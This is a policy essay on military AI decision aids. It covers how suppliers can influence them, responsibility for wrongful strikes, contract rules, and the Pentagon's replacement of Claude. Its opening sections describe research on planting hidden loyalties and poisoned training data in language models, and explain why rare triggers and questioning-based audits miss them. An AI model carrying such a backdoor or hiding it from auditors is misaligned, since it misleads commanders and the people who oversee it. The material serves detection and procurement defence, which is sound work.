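Ordinary acceptance testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. Realistic prompts, like those the Pentagon uses to test Claude Gov, are sensible for measuring everyday errors and refusals. But if a trigger appeared in one of every 10,000 real prompts, a test of 1,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of never including it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An enemy who knew the trigger could activate it deliberately, because decision aids read intercepted messages and social media posts, some of which the enemy writes.

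### Looking for poison in the training data

Checking the training data can work better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger mixed their loyalty examples with ordinary conversations and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When one example in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, so was one of the top three samples. These numbers are small, but one correctly flagged sample can be enough to start an investigation. The loyalty still activated in 55.5 percent of suitable conversations at the lower level of poisoning, while questioning the model revealed almost nothing.

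This method suits fine-tuning data much better than the original training text. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned, assuming clean documents were as long as poisoned ones. An inspector would have to read about 1.85 million random documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it. Scanning all the text by machine would avoid sampling, but normally only the developer has the text. The scan could also miss examples designed to look harmless, which Lamerton and Roger consider a serious limit of their own method.

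### Bias or a plan?

If an auditor finds that a model consistently defends one government, somebody may have trained it to do so, or the web text it learned from may have contained more statements from that government than from its critics. The model's answers look much the same in either case.

An experiment by Lamerton and Roger shows how easily an auditor could accuse the wrong developer. They told an automated auditing program everything about the planted loyalty and ran it 20 times on each model. The smallest model with the planted loyalty showed the behaviour in 40 percent of the runs. The original, unmodified model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent, apparently because of the program's extreme prompts.

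Comparisons give better evidence. When the researchers questioned the middle-sized loyal model, it gave loyal answers 18 percent of the time for its own politician and 4 to 8 percent for four others. A buyer could likewise swap the countries in otherwise identical questions, or compare a supplier's new version with an older one. A preference that is limited to one beneficiary and appears suddenly between versions would be more suspicious than a broad one that matches the public record. To prove intent, investigators would still need the training data, the instructions given to the people who rated answers, or testimony from someone involved.

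A slanted assessment of an enemy can mislead a commander whether or not anyone intended the slant. Intent matters more to the model's buyers, because a supplier that deliberately planted one preference may have hidden others, while a supplier whose model picked up a bias from web data has no reason to resist correcting it.

### The opacity argument in court

The US government made hidden influence a central part of its case in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. According to Parloff's (2026) live account of a hearing on 30 July 2026, the government's lawyer James Harlow compared an AI model with a rifle. He said the army can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification but cannot do the same with a model. Harlow argued that every update therefore gave Anthropic another chance to add limits without telling the department. Judge Lin asked whether a shipment of drones could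 also contain hidden software that made them self-destruct. Harlow replied that ordinary software is still easier to inspect than a large AI model.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that this is true of every company that makes such models. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals in this respect. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and, as the Northern District of California noted, did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

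The detection research supports Harlow's technical point. Experiments such as Lamerton and Roger's could have supplied some of the evidence that Judge Lin found missing, although they used much smaller models and did not examine the Pentagon's own tests. If auditors can question a model known to be loyal and find no sign of that loyalty, a clean audit is also weaker evidence than it seems.

But opacity cannot explain why the government should exclude Anthropic and keep OpenAI or Google. Harlow answered that the department has to trust a model's maker because nobody can fully inspect the model, and that Anthropic had lost that trust by refusing the contract terms and questioning a military operation. Mongan replied that a real saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage, rather than take a public stand on usage limits. Mongan had the better argument about deliberate sabotage.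 His argument is less convincing against the milder possibility that a company trains its own moral views into a model without thinking of this as interference, but any supplier might do that.

### What a buyer can do

A buyer should therefore apply the same checks to every supplier, including the agreeable ones. The most useful thing to negotiate is access to the model's internals. Simple measurements of a model's internal activity have detected some backdoors, according to work cited by Lamerton and Roger, who expect such methods to do better than questioning alone. These methods require the model's internal settings, which a customer who only rents access over a network does not have. Even a military that runs its own copy needs permission and specialists to examine it.

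A contractor's fine-tuning data is probably the best place to start. It is far smaller than the original training text, and the military can make its delivery a condition of the contract. A military that commissions fine-tuning should also keep a copy of the original model. It can then compare the two versions, whereas Hughes and colleagues assumed that a defender would have no clean copy to compare. The comparison would expose changes the contractor made, but not a backdoor already in the original.

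For important questions, a staff can ask a second model from a different maker, since two companies are unlikely to have planted the same loyalty. This check is weaker against poisoned web pages, because both companies may have collected them as training data. It also fails if two contractors sell adapted versions of the same underlying model, so the buyer needs to know which model each product is built on.

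A staff can catch some errors without knowing that a backdoor caused them. If a backdoor adds a false target to a list, an analyst who opens the satellite image may notice the mistake, but checking the listed targets will not reveal a real threat that was left off. To look for omissions, the staff could have analysts review a random sample of the candidates that the software rejected. If 2 percent of the rejections were wrong, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong rejection (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The analysts would have to work from the original images and intercepts, because a summary from the same model might omit the same threat.

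## Does a designer's influence replace the commander's judgement?

Having analysts check what the software rejected protects a commander's judgement only if she would otherwise have judged for herself. On one view, no commander has ever done so, because other people always shape her decisions. She learned from doctrine what a sound plan looks like, staff officers chose what to brief, a mapmaker decided which tracks to draw, and her service bought weapons that suit some plans better than others. On this view, if she can still exercise command under those influences, she can also do so when using a company's software.

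This view has some historical support, even in accounts by the software's critics. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, describes decision aids as the next step in a long trend towards quantifying war. Commanders were already receiving misleading numbers in Vietnam, decades before Maven. American forces there scored villages on enemy presence and government control, but subjective or manipulated reports made the scores unreliable.

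One thing that has changed is how uniform the influence can be. Suppose ten brigades each have a 10 percent chance of overlooking the same threat. If their staffs make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one model that overlooks the threat 10 percent of the time, the chance is one in ten. On average, one brigade misses the threat in both cases, but only a shared blind spot lets an enemy surprise the whole force at once. (Language models vary between runs, so their errors would overlap less than this.)

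Older influences on commanders, such as doctrine and staff officers, have often been as strong as a model designer's, but commanders have had better ways to find them and push back. Doctrine is uniform, like a model, and bad doctrine has misled whole armies. But officers can read and debate it, and their own service can amend it. They can also ask a staff officer why a road is missing from the map. A language model will answer the same question, but its explanation may not match how it produced the map. A company can also change its product for commercial reasons, without the approval that a new edition of doctrine needs.

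### Agency shared between people and software

Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that people and AI share agency, the capacity to make choices and act, when they work together. Machines have no separate agency for people to keep in check, because people designed them and built value judgements into the design. How much room people keep to choose and act depends on the working practice. An aid that only collects reports probably leaves an officer more room than one that recommends a response.

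Bode also criticises the habit of dividing tasks according to whether people or machines do them better. People are bad at staying alert while a machine does the work, which is a problem when the machine monitors and a person decides, even though this arrangement seems to combine their strengths. She warns that a human in the loop may end up "ornamental".

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that the law of war assumes a decision-maker who is rational, unbiased and in control of the tools. She gives the example of an aid meant to identify threats from the way people walk, which may flag a disabled civilian whose movements were not in its training data. If the officer shares the designers' assumptions about how a harmless person moves, he probably won't notice the mistake. Greipl therefore wants people to exercise control throughout a system's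 life, from the decision to invest in it to the review after its use.

This account fits several of the cases well. The Army and the Navy gave their crews very different roles alongside similar automated air-defence systems. Soldiers using Maven got its developers to improve an algorithm, while some of the staff who prepared the Minab target list had come to expect warnings that Maven did not give. Neither "the machine decided" nor "a human decided" describes these events accurately.

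But the influence is far from equal, because a designer's choice can reach tens of thousands of users, most of whom can change almost nothing in return. The account is also less useful to a court deciding whom to hold responsible than to an investigator deciding where to look. If control is spread among investors, developers, trainers and operators, each can blame another. Bode would probably accept part of this criticism, since she presents distributed agency as a legal and ethical challenge without a ready solution.

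### Weighing civilian lives

The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule concerns what the attacker expected, so the actual outcome does not determine whether the attack was lawful. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions against civilian harm. If a commander could avoid that harm by waiting until evening, without any military disadvantage, the large advantage expected from the attack does not excuse her for striking at noon.

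No treaty specifies how many civilian lives a given military advantage can justify. Lawyers instead ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information reasonably available at the time. This standard allows honest disagreement between competent officers, but not carelessness or bad faith. Dorsey argues that this judgement depends on context and on legal and ethical reasoning, and that decision aids may reduce it to a calculation.

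An invented example shows how this could happen. A rocket launcher is parked in a residential street. The aid uses an affected area of 2,000 square metres, a density of one person per 100 square metres and a 20 percent chance of death, and displays an estimate of four civilian deaths. Under the command's policy, a colonel can approve a strike with up to five expected deaths, and anything higher goes to a general. The colonel sees that the estimate is within the limit and approves the strike.

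The density came from an old census, and displaced families have since doubled the street's population. With the correct density, the estimate would be eight, and the general would have to decide. The formula also leaves out the launcher's own rockets, which could explode, and a nearby transformer that supplies a clinic. An officer who considered the street before the estimate might have asked who lives there now and whether the launcher would drive out to the fields at dusk, as it had on the previous two nights. Waiting a few hours could have avoided most of the harm.

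American forces used limits like the colonel's, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values, but the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. The limits were meant to send difficult cases to a higher commander, not to define what was lawful. But people tend to judge a figure by the one next to it, so a limit of five can make four deaths look acceptable before anyone has considered the military value of destroying the launcher.

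The aid also affects how the law would judge the colonel, because it supplies much of the information available to her. If nobody could have known about the displaced families, she has a good defence. If a report on her desk mentioned them, or a drone could have checked the street in time, the estimate of four does not excuse her. The legal standard may also shift. If nearly every officer learns to accept the displayed figure, accepting it will start to look like what a reasonable commander does. The Lieber Institute essay warns of a similar change, in which reliance on these systems gradually alters the law unnoticed.

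Dorsey is right that no estimate can settle whether four deaths are excessive. But the colonel would not have judged better without one, since her own guess could easily have been worse than the census. Estimates can also reveal inconsistency. If she accepts four expected deaths to destroy a launcher on Monday and refuses on Tuesday when nothing else has changed, at least one of her decisions needs explaining. Dorsey accepts that decision aids can sometimes help protect civilians. In this example, much of the problem came from showing a single figure beside a limit. A range of four to eight, with a list of what the formula omits, would have given the colonel more to consider, but she does not decide what the screen shows.

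### Advice a commander could not have reached

If commanders must understand the advice they follow, they may have to reject some of the best advice. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, yet analysts later credited the move with winning the game. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military decision aids to show it too.

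His example is an aid that recommends sending a tank into a town where an officer would normally send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable in streets, so the plan looks reckless. But the software may have calculated that there is almost no enemy infantry nearby and that a tank could reach a crucial bridge before the enemy finishes fortifying it. The commander cannot see this calculation. She can follow her training, which she could defend to any inquiry, or trust the aid and perhaps win a decisive advantage. Trusting the aid also moves risk from some of her soldiers to others, such as the tank's crew.

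Simpson concludes that if a military knows that an aid's advice serves its objectives better, with less risk to soldiers and civilians, its commanders have a duty to follow that advice. He contrasts commanders with patients, who may accept worse treatment because they want to understand it, since they are risking their own health. A commander who insists on an explanation risks other people's lives.

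This serious argument depends heavily on the word "knows". AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself under fixed rules. A military aid has no such record against a real enemy, who also adapts, as Simpson acknowledges. Surprising advice is rare by definition. If an exercise produced 500 recommendations and 2 percent of them were surprising, the evaluators would have ten cases. If seven of those succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

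Even if a commander knows how often surprising recommendations are better than her own plan, whether she should follow them all also depends on how much a loss matters compared with a gain. Suppose that 70 of 100 such recommendations are better than her plan and 30 are worse. If she follows them all, she gets 70 gains and 30 losses. Suppose that if she follows only those her staff can make sense of, she gets 40 gains and five losses. If a loss matters as much as a gain, following them all is slightly better (70 − 30 = 40, against 40 − 5 = 35). If a loss matters three times as much, following them all does harm (70 − 90 = −20), while being selective still helps (40 − 15 = 25). With these numbers, being selective is better whenever a loss matters more than 1.2 times as much as a gain.

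A surprising plan may also come from different values rather than better insight. AlphaGo tries to maximise its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so it would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 percent chance of a large one. Simpson notes that this matters little in Go but could matter a lot in real life. An aid that maximised only the chance of taking the bridge might recommend a plan with 50 more deaths to raise that chance from 89 to 90 percent. The commander could mistake such a plan for brilliance. She could make the same mistake about an error that somebody had planted in the model, especially if her training had taught her to accept strange advice.

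The commander does not need to be able to invent the plan to judge it. She can ask what the aid maximises, what losses the plan would bring if the town turned out to be full of infantry, and whether a drone can check first. If the drone finds no infantry, she can send the tank without knowing how the software produced the plan. Defining independent judgement this way keeps much more of the aid's advantage than forbidding her to follow any advice she could not have reached alone.

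### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, adapt the thought experiment in which a person can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In their version, a person designs the AI that chooses the track. They conclude that the designer shares moral responsibility for the deaths, even though someone else put the AI to use.

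The two authors teach at the US Army's staff college, and they do not think this frees commanders from responsibility. Their main worry is that officers will lose the ability to exercise that responsibility. Following Aristotle, they argue that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating about real cases. An officer who repeatedly accepts a machine's answer gets less of that practice, even when every answer is correct. They also say that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence. Their argument is philosophical and does not measure officers' judgement, but it identifies a loss of practice that accuracy figures would not show.

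Simpson shifts more of the responsibility away from the commander. He imagines a ship's defences engaging 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the firing. She has five milliseconds for each target, and he calls it exploitative to put her in the loop so that the military has someone to blame. In his view, responsibility for a decision aid rests mainly with the bodies that authorise it and regulate its use. A commander who follows their guidance earns neither blame for the aid's bad advice nor praise for its good advice. He also holds that sometimes nobody deserves blame, because the good expected from the system justified the risk to innocent people.

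His argument is convincing for the operator with the button, but less so for a headquarters with hours to plan. A commander there can examine the evidence, ask for another plan or wait. Excusing her whenever she follows an approved aid would also give her a strong reason to follow it, since she would risk blame only by departing from its advice.

The law of war applies mainly to states, so a state remains responsible for what its forces do, whoever wrote the software. A contract may let the state claim money from a supplier, but it cannot transfer the state's duty to protect civilians. A commander can be punished for a war crime, though an honest and reasonable mistake is usually a defence. A designer is much harder to hold criminally liable, because he may have made the relevant choice years earlier without any particular attack in mind.

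Holding one party responsible also does not make the others less responsible. In the Minab case, the officers who approved the target should answer for any check they had time to make but skipped. The Pentagon should answer for the unconnected databases and for cutting the teams that assess civilian harm. If Palantir knew that the staff expected warnings its software did not give, it should answer for failing to correct them.

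### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but sets no minimum. It also does not require a person to approve each attack, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version and later worked on the West Point experiment, said it prohibits no particular weapon. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

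The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and the definition includes weapons whose software finds or ranks possible targets for the operator. The directive therefore covers Patriot's screen, but it does not clearly cover Maven, which sends targets to people who then order a strike with a separate weapon. It may govern a ranking function in one missile battery but not the same function in a headquarters, where the ranking affects many more strikes.

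This could change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September with no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to still be in force. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Bringing Maven under the directive would have a limited effect, because "appropriate" could still mean 20 seconds for each target.

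US targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, covers a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision describes possible future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas a human currently starts the action. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the revision, since the official was describing current practice.

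The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI do cover decision aids, but they come from a 2021 memo that signals what the department should do, which has less force than a directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a review by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The office surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, too few to represent the more than 300 under way. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. In February, the division that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, too few people to closely follow even a small share of the projects.

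### The supplier's values, the state's and the commander's

The colonel's decision about the rocket launcher combined value judgements from three places.

| Whose values | What they decided in the example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's | Which kinds of harm the formula counts, and whether the screen shows one figure or a range | The supplier, or the military if the contract allows it |
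| The state's | The colonel may approve up to five expected deaths | The defence ministry and senior commanders |
| The commander's | Whether destroying the launcher now is worth the harm, or whether to wait | The colonel |

Hegseth's complaint about a supplier's veto concerned only the first row. If the defence ministry took over the software and kept the same formula, the choices in that row would become the state's, but the colonel would still see an estimate of four. Lavender's users were in much the same position, since their own army had reportedly set the threshold they worked under.

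The state has a much better claim than a supplier to limit what a commander may do, since a democratic government answers to voters. Colonels should not each decide for themselves how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Independent judgement means applying the state's rules to a particular situation with an understanding of both, and refusing if the result would be unlawful. A colonel can read a written limit of five civilian deaths, question it and ask a general for an exception, but she cannot do any of this if somebody built the limit into the software without telling her.

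The US government is now writing some of its values into contracts for language models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon gave its buyers standard wording to enforce two principles of the Trump administration, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House memo behind this wording exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It is unclear whether the Pentagon will follow it for military decision aids.

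Officials who decide what counts as neutral are making a value judgement too. Suppose they considered a model biased because it often mentioned civilian harm when nobody had asked about it. A supplier that wanted to keep its contract might train the model to do this less, and the colonel would lose a useful reminder without knowing it.

The same White House memo could also help the colonel. Under it, a vendor that adapts another company's model may have to disclose the instructions, filters and fine-tuning it has added. That information would go to the contracting office, so it would help her only if someone there passed it on.

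## How governments try to take control back

The US government does most of its work against supplier influence through its contracting offices, because they write the terms, choose the companies, decide what documents to demand and collect disclosures. Wei and Shu describe five routes of supplier influence against which each remedy can be judged: policy injection, version drift, withdrawal leverage, audit asymmetry and normative drift.

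### The "any lawful use" order

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy calls for models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). It gives the acquisition chief 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) interprets this to mean that a use of AI must meet only the legal standard that governs force in general, not a stricter one for machines.

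The clause removes a supplier's contractual bans, which are the visible part of policy injection, but not the refusals that the supplier trained into the model. Its effect also depends on what "lawful" means, and the Pentagon writes some of the relevant rules. Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is a department policy that a defense secretary can revise without asking Congress. A supplier that signs the clause may therefore be agreeing to uses that the rules forbid when it signs but allow later.

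The same order gives commands strong reasons to build their habits around AI. Hegseth told his AI office to measure how much people use each system, and he wants funding decisions to depend mainly on such measures. An exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. These incentives should speed up adoption, but they penalise a staff for practising without its software, and it needs that practice to cope if a supplier withdraws.

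### What the suppliers signed

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes. All four agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats.

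A company that advises on strategy can influence what its customer thinks it needs, so these agreements make normative drift more likely. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. But the Pentagon has good reason to want the forecasts, because a company sees its own model before anyone else does. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict by having a government laboratory check each forecast.

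OpenAI's amended contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside combatant commands. Like the Raytheon representative who in 2003 told a Patriot crew not to shoot, such an engineer might notice a mistake that soldiers miss. The commander would then rely on one company both for the software and for warnings about it. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified work.

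Two of the released documents called for OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals of military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision. If they are right, somebody noticed the problem of trained refusals, but the two sides did not adopt this solution.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection for "lawful operational use" of their tools on classified networks, as Valinsky (2026) reported in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. The Miami Herald reports that not all seven had contracts yet. According to the Commercial Dispatch, one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional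 rights. An anonymous source described the agreement, so outsiders cannot compare its wording with the terms the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's limits and the Pentagon's claim

The order's 180 days ended on 8 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its principles for national security work the same day. In them, OpenAI stated that its Pentagon agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons closely resemble the two that Anthropic had refused to drop. Yet the Pentagon maintains that it needs models for "all lawful purposes".

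The contract's wording lets both sides claim success. A passage quoted in inrearkansas's newsletter post *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this ban may exclude very little, and a revised directive could narrow it further. *All Lawful Use*, an online essay, reports that OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant the law as it stood at signing, but disputes that contracts work this way.

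OpenAI's public statement is broader because it makes no exception when policy allows a weapon to act without human control. A Pentagon lawyer who read only the contract and an OpenAI engineer who read only the statement could therefore disagree about whether the model may guide a particular drone. They do not have to settle the question until a commander wants to use the model that way, perhaps during an operation.

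OpenAI can enforce its limits through technical means as well as through the contract. The day after the February deal, OpenAI claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It provides its models through the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and involves its own security-cleared staff. It can also run and update classifiers, programs that check whether a use crosses its limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov or change a running copy. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon excluded a supplier with almost no control after delivery and signed with one that has considerably more. The blacked-out oversight section may restrict what OpenAI can do, but the public cannot check.

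President Trump later ordered agencies to prevent that kind of control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. They may use "contractual clauses or other means" to prevent interference, but a clause can only forbid it. A company that can update its classifiers remotely could still interfere unless the military runs its own copy, as it did with Claude Gov.

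Draft rules quoted by Tech Policy Press would require a supplier to grant the government an "irrevocable" licence to use its AI system for any lawful government purpose. This would weaken a supplier's threat to cancel. But a licence alone doesn't keep the supplier's servers running or oblige the supplier to train the next version.

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and judges it flexible but "profoundly inadequate". The OpenAI agreement illustrates both points. Congress could not have passed a law as quickly as the deal was made, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it was "definitely rushed". But voters cannot read the section on oversight, and the two parties can amend it in private.

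An agency's rights over an AI model also depend on how it buys the model. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. Other purchasing routes divide rights and leverage differently, so two agencies could hold different rights over the same model.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality

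A government can have permission to use a model for every lawful purpose and still not determine how it answers. Trump addressed this in July 2025 with the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and the White House budget office added detailed instructions that December in memo M-26-04. BNO News' *US to impose unbiased AI requirements on federal contractors* (2025) summarises the memo's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model gives factual, objective answers and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it avoids partisan manipulation and that its developers do not deliberately build in ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them.

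Hegseth's January order goes further than the memo because it does not exempt national security systems. He told his AI office to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models. A military decision aid may therefore have to pass a neutrality test.

The Pentagon's October templates turn the principles into contract terms. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an AI answer appears to break the rules. If the contractor fails to correct the problem, the department can treat the failure as a breach of contract. Buyers may adapt the wording to each purchase. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter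 smaller firms.

The demand for truthfulness could help a commander. A model that acknowledged uncertainty might have given the colonel in the earlier example a range instead of a single figure. It would also give her better information than a model whose maker had trained it to leave out uncomfortable facts.

Neutrality is harder to achieve because some military questions have no neutral answer. If a vehicle has a 70 percent chance of being a valid target, then by the threshold rule, recommending a strike implies that a wrongful strike is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed target (0.7/0.3), while recommending holding fire implies that it is worse than that. A threshold of 0.5 is also a moral position, because it counts a wrongful strike and a missed target as equally bad. If the model makes no recommendation, the commander doesn't get the advice she asked for. FedScoop's *OMB lays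 out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* cites a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible".

The rules therefore replace some of a supplier's values with the government's. The government should at least state its values precisely. If the Pentagon told suppliers to treat a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a miss, officers could debate the number and engineers could test for it. A supplier told to be neutral has to guess which answers officials will dislike.

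The documents that vendors must provide also narrow audit asymmetry a little. According to FedScoop, agencies can ask for summaries of the training process and evaluation scores, but the budget office told them to avoid requesting a model's weights, which are its internal settings. Without the weights, auditors cannot use some of the more promising methods of finding a backdoor.

Fifteen business days is about three weeks. At the lower rate of the Iran campaign in March, 300 targets a day, American forces would strike 6,300 targets before the contractor had to reply. A command could stop using the model in the meantime, but only if it had a replacement ready.

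### Replacing Claude

On 27 February, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that the transition was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The change took 220 days instead of the planned 181.

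Accounts differ on when the military stopped using Claude in Maven. Michael said all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", but several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military was still using it in the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. A few teams may have kept using it after most had switched. If a strike had gone wrong in September, investigators would have needed to know which company's model had processed the intelligence.

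Removing Claude took more than seven months, partly because Maven's other functions had come to depend on it. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the Patriot and West Point studies, told the BBC that the long removal showed these systems are "not just plug and play". According to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, newer suppliers said that getting a model onto a classified network now takes less than three months, compared with 18 months or more before the dispute.

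People involved also disagree about what users lost. Republic World reports that Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters they considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and wanted the replacement to succeed, while contractors who had built their work around Claude had reason to want to keep it.

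A government official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which could not read email, run agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect to other software. A better model on the same platform would have had the same limits, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude itself.

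None of these accounts compares the models' mistakes. Models differ so much on escalation that replacing Claude may well have changed the advice staffs received. The Pentagon could have checked by giving both models the same past cases for a month and having officers review every case where the recommendations differed, but no such comparison is public.

The replacement models also contain their makers' values. Vincent's article calls them "military-tuned" but does not explain what changed, and EdgeRunner's experiment showed that military fine-tuning can leave a model's refusal rate almost unchanged. OpenAI told Amnesty International (2026) that it builds principles such as human safety, human rights and human control into its commercial models' behaviour so that they do not help with serious abuses. The version for classified networks may follow different rules. Even so, the Pentagon has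 moved from one company's trained values to those of several, and it has published no test of how those values differ.

Having several suppliers weakens the threat of withdrawal. If each of three suppliers had a 10 percent chance of restricting its service in a given year, and each acted independently, the chance that all three would do so that year would be one in 1,000. The chance that at least one would do so would be about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10 percent for a single supplier. A command would almost never have all three restricted at once, but it would have to switch models more often, and its staff would need to practise doing so. However, the suppliers may not act independently. In the week of the May agreements, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, according to the Miami Herald, and a scandal could lead to similar protests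 at several companies at once.

Changing suppliers does not undo habits the software has already created. An official told Vincent that team members must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted to force people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable for routine documents. In a targeting cell, however, the same rule might lead analysts to stop forming their own view of a report before they see the AI's output.

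### A control layer owned by the state

Wei and Shu want to make suppliers easier to replace by placing their models inside software that the state owns. Their design has six layers, and a report of a suspected missile launcher beside a school shows how they would work:

1. The input layer records where the report came from, how reliable the source is and how uncertain the details are.
2. One or more commercial models assess the report and produce structured advice, never a command.
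3. The state's orchestration layer chooses the model, converts its answer into a common format, and turns to another model or a person if confidence is too low.
4. The constraint and review layer applies the state's own rules. A rule might send every target near a school to a specialist in civilian harm.
5. The authorisation layer ensures that nothing happens until a person with the proper authority approves it.
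6. The audit layer logs the model, version, prompts, rules and human changes, and lets the staff return quickly to an earlier version.

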